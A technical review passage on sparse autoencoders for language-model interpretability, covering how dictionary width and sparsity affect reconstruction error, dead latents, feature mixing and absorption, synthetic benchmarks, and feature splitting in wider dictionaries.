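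These exponents aren't directly comparable with those of the joint law, because O'Neill and colleagues fitted no floor. Fitting the GPT-4 values in the table without a floor gives exponents of about −0.09 at k = 32 and −0.11 at k = 128, so width helped somewhat more on the embeddings. But the embedding datasets are small. The widest dictionary has nearly 14,000 latents, or one for every 11 computer science abstracts, and at that ratio an SAE may begin to memorise its data.

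*Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which studies how well part of a dictionary can replace the whole, refits the law on token activations and gets quite different values. It also adds a third variable g, the number of latents kept after ranking them and dropping the rest. The fit covers TopK SAEs with about 16,000 to 65,000 latents and has an R² of 0.978. When no latents are dropped (g = n), the fitted values imply that the first term hardly depends on width at k = 32 and falls as about n^−0.12 at k = 128. Width again helps more at larger k, but the GPT-4 values would overestimate its benefit for these SAEs at both settings.

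The width exponent also differs between layers of the same model. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted the law separately at all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using the 844 residual-stream SAEs in Gemma Scope. They then tried to predict each layer's exponent from the shape of its activations, using measures such as curvature and intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which activations vary locally. These measures predicted the exponents of layers left out of the fit, and explained variation that a layer's depth couldn't reliably explain.

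Intrinsic dimension and curvature tend to change together in a language model, so Zaher and colleagues also trained SAEs on 150 synthetic manifolds in which they could vary the two separately. Intrinsic dimension governed how quickly the error fell with width, and curvature governed how much error remained at the largest width. This fits the concern that SAEs spend latents on dividing curved sets into smaller pieces. The evidence from Gemma is weaker because only two widths are available for most layers. With two points, it is impossible to tell whether the error falls slowly or has a high floor, and Zaher and colleagues acknowledge that their exponents understate the true ones wherever a floor exists.

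### Training to convergence or to a budget

The joint law applies to SAEs trained until they stop improving, which takes much more compute as the width grows. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to converge grew roughly as n^0.6 for GPT-2 small and n^0.65 for GPT-4. Computation per token is roughly proportional to width, so quadrupling the width of a GPT-4 SAE takes about 2.5 times as many tokens and 10 times as much compute. At k = 32, quadrupling the width lowers the error from 0.47 to 0.42. Raising k to 128 at the original width lowers it to 0.39 and adds little computation per token, since most of the computation goes to scoring all the latents.

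The number of tokens needed for convergence grows more slowly than width, so each latent gets less training data. A tenfold increase in width at fixed k more than halves the average number of times a latent fires before convergence. Gao and colleagues note that this trend must eventually break, because otherwise the number of tokens that train each latent would approach zero.

The alternative is to fix a compute budget and look for the lowest error it can buy, without waiting for convergence. With C as a fraction of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted

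$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

Increasing compute tenfold removes 18% of the reconstruction error above the floor. Raising compute from a ten-millionth to a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's lowers the error from about 0.31 to 0.24.

Templeton and colleagues used this approach at Anthropic to plan their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. Their loss combined squared error with an L1 penalty, and they treated compute as proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps. The lowest loss for each compute budget fell approximately as a power law. As the budget grew, the best number of latents increased somewhat faster than the best number of steps, so here too the data per latent shrank. They used this analysis to choose the number of steps for their 34-million-latent dictionary.

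Gao and colleagues call the fixed-budget approach arguably unprincipled for SAEs. The lowest loss per unit of compute is a sensible target for a language model because its predictions are what people use, whereas an SAE is trained for its latents. Training to convergence removes the effect of stopping early, but errors at different widths are still hard to compare fairly because a wider SAE has a looser bottleneck.

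### Larger subject models

Larger subject models are harder to reconstruct. Gao and colleagues found that, within the GPT-4 family at k = 32, SAEs for larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as width increased. A width that works on a small research model is therefore likely to give a higher error on a large one.

Keeping the expansion factor constant may offset some of this, since the width then grows with the hidden size. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained one TopK SAE per model on activations from all its layers, treating each layer's vector as a separate training example. With an expansion factor of 64 and k = 32, the FVU stayed between 0.08 and 0.11 for five Pythia models from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. It was 0.21 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.30 for Llama 3.2 3B, even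 though their dictionaries were wider. Differences between model families can therefore outweigh the benefit of a wider dictionary.

### Damage to the subject model's predictions

A lower FVU usually means less damage to the subject model's predictions if other conditions stay the same. When Gao and colleagues held L0 fixed and varied only the width, downstream loss closely followed a power law in the reconstruction error. This relationship did not hold in some other cases, such as when they changed k after training.

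Even the largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained, with 16 million latents, leaves GPT-4 predicting only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute, although it scores 98.2% on the older scale. They trained it on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations but lacked the compute to bring it to convergence.

Comparisons between models or layers are less reliable than comparisons between widths. Lawson and colleagues found that their SAE for Gemma 2 2B had a lower FVU than their SAE for Llama 3.2 3B but raised the loss by 1.48, compared with 0.35 for Llama. When they mapped each layer's activations into the final layer's coordinates before encoding them, the FVU for Pythia-410m fell from 0.081 to 0.073, but the increase in loss doubled from 0.41 to 0.83.

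Gao and colleagues found similar mismatches between normalised error and damage to predictions within GPT-2 small. Replacing activations with their reconstructions hurt predictions more at each successive layer, even across the last layers, where the normalised error fell. At most layers, the first token's activation vector is more than ten times as long as those of other tokens. SAEs reconstruct it with a very low normalised error, yet replacing it with its reconstruction hurts predictions more than replacing other tokens does, probably because later tokens rely on its unusual size. Later tokens were also harder to reconstruct, so errors measured on stretches of 64 tokens may understate the error on longer texts.

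The direction of the error also matters, and FVU doesn't measure it. Zaher and colleagues cite earlier work in which an SAE's reconstruction raised the downstream loss several times as much as a random change of the same size. SAE errors therefore tend to fall along directions that the subject model uses.

### Dead latents

The benefit of added width depends on how many of the new latents are alive. In the dictionaries trained by Templeton and colleagues, about 2% of latents were dead at 1 million latents, 35% at 4 million and 65% in the largest dictionary. The largest had eight times as many latents as the 4-million dictionary but only a little over four times as many live ones.

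When Gao and colleagues did nothing to prevent dead latents, up to 90% of the latents in a 2-million-latent SAE on GPT-2 small died, which made the reconstruction error substantially worse. One of their two remedies was to start training with each latent's encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction, so that a latent initially fires on vectors it can help reconstruct.

The second is an auxiliary loss. At each step, it takes the error that the active latents have left, $e = x - \hat{x}$, and has the 512 dead latents with the highest scores try to reconstruct it:

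$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aux}} = \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2$$

Training adds this extra loss to the main loss with a small weight, typically 1/32. It gives dead latents a gradient that pushes them towards what the other latents fail to reconstruct, until they start to appear in the top k. The extra loss increases compute by about 10%. With both remedies, only 7% of the latents in the 16-million-latent SAE were dead.

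Later experiments confirm that the auxiliary loss greatly reduces the number of dead latents. In *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), which describes SAEs on three layers of Qwen3-8B, almost no latents were dead in dictionaries of 65,536 trained with the loss. Without it, between 61% and 83% of the latents in standard SAEs were dead, depending on the layer. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) applies SAEs to text embeddings for medical search. Without the loss, 29% of the latents in a dictionary of 9,216 were dead at k = 64, 14% at k = 128 and 4% at k = 256. This decline is expected, since a larger k gives every latent more chances to fire. Adding the loss at k = 64 reduced the average number of dead latents from 2,713 to 38.

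The auxiliary loss doesn't always revive dead latents when k is small. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) applies TopK SAEs to a weather-forecasting network. SAEs with a low k needed much more data to revive their dead latents, especially when the dictionary was wide, and some never revived them all. At low k, width had no measurable effect on the final error, possibly because many of the added latents stayed dead.

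Some of these latents may fire rarely rather than never. On the synthetic data of *SynthSAEBench* (2026), many BatchTopK latents counted as dead at an L0 of 15 despite the auxiliary loss, but they still fired, at intervals longer than the period used to test for dead latents. The usual test period of 10 million tokens can cause the same problem in very wide dictionaries. With 16 million latents and k = 32, the average latent fires once in about 520,000 tokens, so one that fires 20 times less often will often count as dead. A latent for a rare but real property could easily fire that rarely.

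### Uneven use of the dictionary

Live latents may still contribute very unequally. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that TopK SAEs explain a high share of the variance by relying on a small, redundant part of the dictionary. They compared TopK with their own design, which replaces the hard limit on active latents with an L1 penalty that is weaker for latents that are already often active, and a penalty on the squared size of the activations.

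On Pythia 70M, with 4,096 latents and about 128 active, TopK explained 90% of the variance and their design 85%. In the TopK dictionary, the busiest 10% of latents accounted for 86% of all activation, compared with 48% in the alternative. On Llama 3.1 8B, with 131,072 latents, the gap in variance explained was larger, and so was the number of dead latents:

| L0 (approximate) | Variance explained, TopK | Variance explained, alternative | Dead, TopK | Dead, alternative |
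|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 88% | 55% |
| 64 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 80% | 45% |
| 128 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 80% | 39% |

At k = 32, the TopK dictionary had about 16,000 working latents out of 131,072, and these explained half of the variance. At least two of its decoder directions were practically identical, with a cosine similarity of 1.000. It still had the lower error of the two dictionaries, even though most of its width was unused.

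The dead-latent figures don't reflect normal practice, however. Chaudhry and colleagues used no auxiliary loss for their SAEs, and they trained the Llama SAEs on only about 400 million tokens, a hundredth of what OpenAI's largest SAE received. The experiments on Qwen3-8B suggest that most of those latents would have stayed active with an auxiliary loss, the standard remedy.

The evidence for redundancy is also mixed. A single duplicated pair is enough to produce a maximum similarity of 1.000. The 90th percentile of similarity describes more of the dictionary. It was higher for TopK on Llama but lower on Pythia, where TopK had 0.33 against 0.63 with about 32 active latents. Chaudhry and colleagues count a low value as better on Llama and a high value as better on Pythia, so this measure is hard to use as evidence for either design.

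Redundancy also may not be why TopK explains more variance. The alternative design shrinks activations more, which raises its error regardless of redundancy. In a synthetic test with very similar true directions, more than 96% of TopK's latents were dead, and it explained less variance than the alternative. Uneven use of latents isn't necessarily a defect either. If some features are far more common than others, a dictionary that matched them perfectly would also have a few latents that activate very often and many that rarely do.

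## Experiments in which the true features are known

No one has a complete list of the features in a trained language model, so to check latents against the true features, researchers have to use artificial activations built from features they chose. They pick a set of feature directions, decide how often each feature occurs and which ones tend to occur together, and add up the features present in each input to make an activation vector. They then train an SAE on the vectors alone and compare its decoder directions with the chosen ones. If the features are perpendicular, a latent that matches one feature exactly has a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of 1 to that feature and 0 to all the others.

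Artificial data also has a known true L0, the average number of features present in an input. Researchers can build a ground-truth SAE by setting its directions by hand to those of the true features, then compare its error with a trained SAE's.

### When k is too small or too large

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026; first circulated in 2025) use experiments with known true features to argue that k has a correct value. Most papers treat k as a free choice between sparsity and accuracy, assuming that any reasonably small value is acceptable.

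Their smallest experiment has five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each is present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. The first feature is positively correlated with the other four, which are otherwise unrelated. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features exactly. BatchTopK allows the average L0 to be fractional, so they trained another SAE with an L0 of 1.8, starting from the correct solution. Training moved it away from that solution. The latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of the first feature, but no component of the remaining three.

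When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the correlations negative, the four latents gained a negative component instead. They consider this especially harmful because most pairs of topics rarely occur together in ordinary text. For example, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative component of Harry Potter.

A larger experiment used 50 features in 100 dimensions, with randomly chosen correlations and a true L0 of 11. At an L0 of 11, the SAE again learned every feature. At 5, all of its latents were mixtures of features, and those for common features were the worst. At 18, it still mixed some features, but many latents were correct. In this model, setting k too low did more harm than setting it too high.

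The damage from a small k can also be permanent. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training at an L0 of 20 and gradually lowered it to 11, the SAE learned the correct features. When they started at 2 and raised it to 11, many latents were still wrong at the end. Makhzani and Frey lowered k during training to stop hidden units from dropping out, and the same schedule would avoid this problem.

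### Why the wrong dictionary has the lower error

In the 50-feature model, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73 at an L0 of 5, compared with 4.88 for the ground-truth SAE at the same L0. The ground-truth SAE represents five features accurately but leaves out about six others, while a mixed latent in the trained SAE can account for parts of several features at once.

The simplest case in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's proof has two perpendicular features of strength 1 and two latents, only one of which can be active. Let the second latent have the correct direction f₂, and the first the direction cos θ f₁ + sin θ f₂. The dictionary is correct when θ is 0, and a larger θ means more mixing. If the first feature occurs alone with probability P₁ and both occur together with probability P₁₂, the average squared error is

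$$E(\theta) = P_1 \sin^2\theta + P_{12}\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

The first term is the error that mixing adds when only the first feature is present, because the mixed latent wrongly includes some of the second. The other term falls as θ rises from 0, because a mixed direction is closer to the sum of the two features. For small θ, the first term grows as θ² and the other falls by an amount proportional to θ, so a little mixing always lowers the total error if the features ever occur together. With P₁ = 0.20 and P₁₂ = 0.05, the lowest error is 0.038, at an angle of about 13 degrees, compared with 0.050 for the correct dictionary.

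The full proof shows that when L0 is below its true value, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error, so gradient descent moves away from it, as it did in the five-feature experiment. Unlike the trained SAEs, the SAE in the simple case has no biases. It also mixes any features that occur together, whereas the trained SAEs in the five-feature experiment mixed only correlated features.

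This is a problem for the usual way of comparing SAE designs, which is to plot their error against L0. In the 50-feature model, the ground-truth SAE had a higher error than the trained SAEs at every L0 below 11. A training method that always found the true features would therefore look worse at those L0s, and a researcher might discard it. The problem is less serious above the true L0, where the correct dictionary has enough active latents to represent every feature present, but even there a low error doesn't show that a dictionary is correct.

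### When the dictionary is too narrow

Making an SAE too narrow has a similar effect. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) began by studying this in SAEs with a single latent. Suppose, as before, that musical instruments occur on 25% of tokens and violins on 5%. Instruments other than violins then occur on 20% of tokens, and the formula above applies with P₁ = 0.20 and P₁₂ = 0.05. It predicts that the latent's violin component will be 0.24 times as large as its instrument component. When Chanin et al. trained an SAE on two features with these probabilities, the ratio was about a quarter.

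A stronger L1 penalty didn't prevent the mixing in this case. Violins occur only where an instrument is already present, so including them doesn't make the latent fire on more tokens. Chanin and colleagues also tried features that were correlated without one implying the other:

- When the second feature occurred on 20% of inputs that contained the first and on 10% of the rest, the latent mixed the two under a weak L1 penalty but not under a strong one.
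- When they swapped these percentages, the latent gained a negative component of the second feature, whatever the penalty.
- When the features were independent, the latent learned the first feature correctly, but the SAE's constant offset took on some of the second.

An SAE with two latents learned the correct features in both correlated cases, so the mixing came from the lack of a second latent.

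Chanin and colleagues looked for the same effect in language models by adding latents to trained SAEs. If existing latents contain parts of features that have no latent of their own, those parts should move into the new latents. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B for 250 million tokens, then made a second version of each with 64 more latents. After training both versions for another 250 million tokens, they measured how far the old decoder directions had shifted along the new ones and subtracted the shift along 64 random directions.

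The Gemma experiments used widths from 128 to 65,536. The shift was much larger at widths of 4,096 and below, but it was still above zero at the largest width. Changing L0 between about 5 and 200 had much less effect, though BatchTopK SAEs had somewhat more mixing at very low L0. This is compatible with *Sparse but Wrong*, because the measure detects only the mixing that new latents remove. It can miss mixing among features that already have latents, which is the kind that a small k causes.

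In one example of this shift, adding a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents produced one that fired on links to CSS stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most in the opposite direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that such links use. This is consistent with a general latent having contained part of a more specific feature, though it is only one case.

### Less mixing, more absorption

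A wider dictionary reduces mixing but, as the theory predicts, leaves more room for absorption. *Feature Hedging* compares the two effects, which differ in cause and in what they do to a latent:

| | Mixing from a narrow dictionary | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Reconstruction error | Pressure for sparsity |
| Latents available | Only one of the two features has its own | Both features have their own |
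| Relationship needed | Any correlation | One feature implies the other |
| Effect on the general latent's encoder | Adds some of the specific feature | Subtracts some of the specific feature |
| Effect of greater width | Less mixing | More absorption |

In the instrument example, mixing adds some violin to every piano, whereas absorption makes the instrument latent fail to fire on violins. Chanin and colleagues therefore expect that narrowing a dictionary to avoid absorption will increase mixing.

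If two features are correlated but each often occurs without the other, a wide enough SAE can separate them without absorption, because neither is the other's parent. For features in a hierarchy, no width avoids both problems. An SAE with more latents than there are true features may also learn a combination latent, such as "red triangle", for features that already have their own latents, a risk that Chanin and colleagues credit to earlier work by Demian Till.

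Raising k towards the true L0 involves no such conflict, because it both reduces mixing and weakens the incentive for absorption in TopK SAEs. But the correct k depends on the width. In the 50-feature model, the 25 most common features account for about 69% of all occurrences, or 7.6 of the 11 features in an average input. An SAE whose 25 latents perfectly represented only those features would have an L0 of 7.6, while one with 50 latents representing all the features would need 11. So k should rise with width if the wider dictionary adds features that the narrower one lacked, but can stay the same if it only replaces general latents with specific ones.

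### Estimating the right k in a language model

In a real model, the true L0 is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it from the decoder alone. If many latents contain parts of the same features, their directions should resemble one another more than they would in a correct dictionary. They measure the average resemblance over all pairs of the n latents:

$$c_{\mathrm{dec}} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(w_i, w_j)\right|$$

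where wᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i. The researcher trains SAEs at several values of L0 and looks for the lowest c_dec. In the 50-feature model, it was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

The first version of the paper relied mainly on a different indicator, the n-th largest projection of training activations onto every decoder direction, with n set to about half the width. At that rank, the input should lack the latent's property, so a correct dictionary should give a value near zero. A high value suggests that unrelated features have leaked into the decoder directions.

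Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this second indicator on BatchTopK SAEs with about 32,000 latents, trained on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. They also measured sparse probing, in which a simple classifier tries to detect a known property from a small number of latents. Across more than 100 such tasks, performance also peaked at an L0 of about 200. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the indicator was lowest at an L0 of 200 to 250. In the same models, c_dec was lowest at a similar or slightly smaller L0.

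Most of the open SAEs they found in the Neuronpedia catalogue had an L0 below 100, and they conclude that most SAEs in use have too small a k. The evidence is better for a lower limit on L0 than for an exact value. On layer 5 of Gemma, the indicator hardly changed over a long range above 200 that included its lowest point, so they relied on the bend in the curve. They describe the indicator as an imperfect guide that is useful for avoiding an L0 that is clearly too low.

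The agreement with sparse probing is helpful because the two measures use different information. But probing performance isn't a direct test of whether latents match features, since it also depends on how often latents fire. c_dec can also rise for reasons other than mixing, such as full absorption, where the violin latent's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the instrument direction.

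### Larger synthetic tests

Fifty perpendicular features are a very easy problem. *SynthSAEBench* has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, so their directions can't all be perpendicular. Some features are far more common than others, and 10,880 of them belong to hierarchies like the one that links "golden retriever" to "dog" and "animal". An average input contains 34 features. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, to imitate the usual case in which an SAE has fewer latents than there are features.

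The benchmark scores each latent as a detector of the feature it resembles most. The score, F1, is high only if the latent fires on most occurrences of the feature and rarely fires without it. The best SAEs scored about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for classifiers trained on the correct labels. As L0 rose from 15 to 45, latents missed fewer occurrences of their features but fired more often when the features were absent. An L0 of 25 suited most designs. This is below the true L0 of 34, as expected for a dictionary with room for only a quarter of the features.

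Better reconstruction didn't mean better recovery here either. Matryoshka SAEs, which also train smaller parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on their own, had the highest F1 but explained relatively little variance. The SAEs that reconstructed the input most accurately used matching pursuit, which chooses latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next, but they recovered the features poorly. When *SynthSAEBench* squeezed the same features into fewer dimensions, matching pursuit explained more variance and recovered the features even less well.

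Matching an SAE's width and L0 to their true values may not be enough to recover the features when they overlap heavily. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) places 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at once, and trains SAEs with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained between 67% and 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. TopK SAEs recovered nearly all of them in one of the two versions of the data, so recovery was possible in at least that version.

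This test has much more interference between features than *SynthSAEBench*. If all active features are equally strong, reading one feature along its own direction typically picks up interference from the others of about 0.44 times that strength, compared with about 0.21 in *SynthSAEBench*. The failure is a reason not to rely on explained variance alone, but because of the extra interference, it may be a poor guide to recovery rates in a language model with thousands of dimensions.

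Results also depend on how researchers count a recovered feature. *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?* (2024) applies SAEs of different widths to simulated gene-expression data with known hidden variables, and records the highest correlation that any latent reaches with a hidden variable. That correlation can rise with width because there are more latents to choose from, and it doesn't show whether one latent or several respond to the same variable. *SynthSAEBench* addresses both problems by matching latents and features one to one and by counting how many different features the latents track.

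Researchers can also use synthetic data to check the benchmarks they apply to real models. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses 35 SAEs trained on the *SynthSAEBench* data, an oracle with perfect directions and activations, and three deliberately damaged SAEs, including one with a shuffled decoder. A reliable benchmark should rank the oracle first and the damaged SAEs last.

### From known features to real models

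All these experiments assume a definite list of features. In a language model, the list may continue through ever rarer features with no clear end. Chanin and colleagues think that SAEs for language models almost certainly have fewer latents than the model has features, since even very wide SAEs appear to miss some. If so, no k gives perfect recovery, and an estimate such as 200 is at best the right k for one width, one layer and one set of training texts.

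Some features may not be discrete either. A point on a feature manifold can be described by its position along the manifold's axes or by the patch it falls in. The two descriptions use different numbers of active latents, and nothing in the data makes either number the true one. The experiment with 64 added latents is similarly ambiguous, because an old latent that covered a whole region would also shift when new latents took over parts of it, even if the region contained no separate features to mix.

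Chanin and Garriga-Alonso limit their claims to features that are single directions, but argue that SAEs fail even without more complicated ones. *SynthSAEBench* makes the same argument against those who blame the failures of SAEs on the way language models represent information. Its data consist of linear features by construction, and every SAE design still falls short. This answers the objection well, but doesn't establish that a real model has a correct k. According to the benchmark's limitations section, nobody knows what number of features or degree of correlation and hierarchy would be realistic.

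Another possible objection is that 4,096 latents can't be expected to recover 16,384 features. *SynthSAEBench* argues that SAEs face this situation in practice, and that the goal is a method whose latents each match one feature cleanly even when many features have no latent. The objection doesn't apply to the experiments with 50 features, where the SAEs had enough latents and still mixed features when k was too small. Chanin is an author of *Sparse but Wrong*, *Feature Hedging*, *SynthSAEBench* and *A is for Absorption*, so independent replication would strengthen the case.

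Even when a true L0 exists, it is an average over inputs. If the features in the five-feature model were independent, only about 35% of inputs would contain exactly two of them, so a TopK SAE with k = 2 would have the wrong number of active latents on most inputs. BatchTopK lets the number of active latents vary between inputs but still applies one cutoff to every latent. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found signs that an L0 of 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each latent, did much better than BatchTopK SAEs on the probing tasks when L0 was that high.

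## What a wider dictionary finds that a narrower one does not

If SAEs for language models have fewer latents than the models have features, as Chanin and colleagues suspect, a wider dictionary should uncover features that a narrower one lacks. But the extra latents may also represent finer versions of features the narrower one already had. To find out which happens, researchers train SAEs of several widths on activations from the same layer of the same model, then look for the closest counterpart in the narrower dictionary to each latent in the wider one.

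The usual measure of closeness is the cosine similarity between decoder directions. Another is how often two latents fire on the same text, which takes much more computation to measure. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared the two on dictionaries for GPT-2 small and found that they largely agree for latents with a decoder similarity above 0.5 (R² = 0.87).

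### Splitting in trained models

Anthropic's 2023 paper *Towards Monosemanticity* described feature splitting in a one-layer model. As Leask and colleagues recount, one of its SAEs had a single latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. A wider SAE had three base64 latents, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. Similarly, narrow SAEs had latents for mathematical text in general, while wider ones had latents for particular kinds of mathematics.

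Templeton and colleagues saw the same pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet. Their 1-million-latent dictionary has one latent for San Francisco, the 4-million dictionary has two, and the 34-million dictionary has eleven, all close to the original in direction but more specific in meaning. They also found latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio near the widest dictionary's latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, and latents for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite further away.

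In the same neighbourhood, both wider dictionaries also have a group of latents for earthquakes. The 1-million dictionary has no counterpart, and none of its nearest latents seem related to earthquakes.

Because so many latents died in the wider dictionaries, the number of live latents grew only about 11-fold from the narrowest to the widest. The number of San Francisco latents grew by about the same factor. If every latent had split at that rate, there would have been no room for latents on new topics such as earthquakes. But one example can't establish how much of a dictionary goes to splitting existing latents.

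### How common a concept must be

Templeton and colleagues tested which concepts get their own latents by giving the model short prompts that each named a concept, such as a particular physicist. They took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token and had Claude 3 Sonnet explain what each one responds to. A person then judged whether any of the explanations was specific to the concept.

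Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in the widest dictionary. They then tested coverage more systematically, using 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They estimated how often each concept occurs by searching for its name in text similar to the SAEs' training data. Frequently mentioned elements almost always had a latent, while rarely mentioned ones usually didn't. Wider dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts, and the frequency above which a concept usually had a latent was similar in all four categories.

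The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having a latent was consistently slightly below one divided by the number of live latents:

| Width | Live latents (approximate) | San Francisco latents | Frequency for an even chance of a latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.0 million | 1 | slightly below 1 in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4 million | 2.7 million | 2 | slightly below 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
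| 34 million | 12 million | 11 | slightly below 1 in 12 million tokens |

By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents. Templeton and colleagues also infer that if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn each concept, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of features learned. This growth is faster than the n^0.65 that Gao and colleagues measured for GPT-4.

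The rule is approximate. Searching for a name such as "lead" gives false matches, and the count of live latents may leave out some that work but fire very rarely.

A reconstruction can include a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a latent for large non-capital cities and a latent for places in New York State could identify together. Conversely, a new latent for a rare element might add information that the narrow dictionary lacked, or it might only duplicate what several general latents already represented, and frequencies alone can't distinguish these cases.

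### Moving latents between dictionaries

In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask tested whether latents from a wide SAE add information that a narrower one lacks. They trained eight SAEs with an L1 penalty on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304, or expansion factors from 1 to 128. They then inserted latents from a wide SAE into a narrow one. An inserted latent keeps its encoder and decoder directions, so it fires on the same inputs as before and adds its usual contribution to the narrow SAE's reconstruction. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent has supplied information that the narrow SAE lacked. If the error rises, the narrow SAE was already representing that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

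The musical instruments from earlier show how this works. Suppose the narrow SAE has a single instrument latent, whose direction has a cosine similarity c with the violin vector, of length 1. The latent's best activation for a violin is c, which leaves a squared error of 1 − c². Inserting a perfect violin latent adds the whole violin vector on top of the instrument latent's contribution, and the error becomes c². At c = 0.9, it rises from 0.19 to 0.81. Insertion helps only if

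$$c^2 < 1 - c^2, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad c < \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2} \approx 0.71$$

Bussmann and Leask used a threshold of 0.7, which they call somewhat arbitrary but which is close to this value. They call a wide latent novel if its similarity to every narrow latent is at most 0.7, and a reconstruction latent otherwise. When they inserted the latents of the 1,536 dictionary into the 768 dictionary one at a time, the two groups behaved quite differently:

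| Type | Latents | Lowered the error | Raised the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 657 | 628 (96%) | 29 (4%) |
| Reconstruction | 879 | 281 (32%) | 598 (68%) |

One of the novel latents fires on the phrase "make sure". The most similar latent in the narrow dictionary, with a similarity of only 0.35, fires on words such as "suggest" and "note". Both SAEs reconstruct text less accurately where the novel latent fires, but the narrow one's error rises twice as much (0.59 compared with 0.29).

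The proportion of novel latents depends on the criterion. By similarity, 43% of the 1,536 latents are novel, but 59% lower the error when inserted. Some of the difference may come from latents in the narrower SAE that respond only weakly to an input. In the violin example, if c is 0.9 but the instrument latent's activation is only 0.5, inserting the violin latent lowers the error from 0.35 to 0.25. Bussmann and Leask say that in their wider SAEs in general, about 35% of latents are novel and 65% are reconstruction latents.

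Inserting all 657 novel latents lowered the narrow SAE's error by almost 10%. The 1,536-latent SAE's error is 18% lower than the narrow SAE's, so the novel latents provide about half of the improvement. To complete the transition, Bussmann and Leask swapped the reconstruction latents for their counterparts. They linked every pair with a similarity above 0.7 and swapped each resulting group as a unit. These groups were small, such as one narrow latent and its two wide variants. Most swaps reduced the number of active latents but slightly increased the error. By inserting and swapping latents, Leask and colleagues moved gradually from 768 latents to 12,288, doubling the width each time. They did the same with two Gemma Scope SAEs of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

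In Gemma Scope, inserted latents tended to help when their similarity to narrow latents was below about 0.4. One possible reason is that several narrow latents can together represent a wide one that none of them closely resembles. For example, four perpendicular directions, each with a similarity of 0.4 to a vector, capture 64% of its squared length. The threshold and the proportion of novel latents therefore have to be measured for each pair of SAEs.

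Bussmann and Leask also built a combined dictionary by collecting the novel latents from SAEs of increasing width and retraining the decoder. With about 40,000 latents, it had a lower error than their ordinary SAE with 98,304. This suggests that much of the widest dictionary is redundant, but the comparison is uneven because, without the swaps that reduce L0, the combined dictionaries use many more latents per token. One with 10,485 latents had an L0 of 110, compared with 44 for an ordinary SAE with 12,288.

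### Latents made of other latents

Leask and colleagues use these experiments to question whether SAEs can find canonical units, meaning a set that is complete, unique and atomic (not divisible into smaller parts). Novel latents show that the narrower dictionaries are incomplete. Some reconstruction latents closely resemble several narrow latents at once, which suggests they may not be atomic. In those cases, the wider SAE has combined latents, as the theory predicts when combining them means one fewer latent has to be active.

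Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used an average of four to reconstruct each direction. It reconstructed the direction of a latent that fires on Albert Einstein from meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. For the Android operating system latent, it used meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

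To test whether these decompositions are meaningful, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini explanations of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the matching latent from five candidates. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of similar width. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with that of the most similar ordinary latent and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE became only slightly less accurate.

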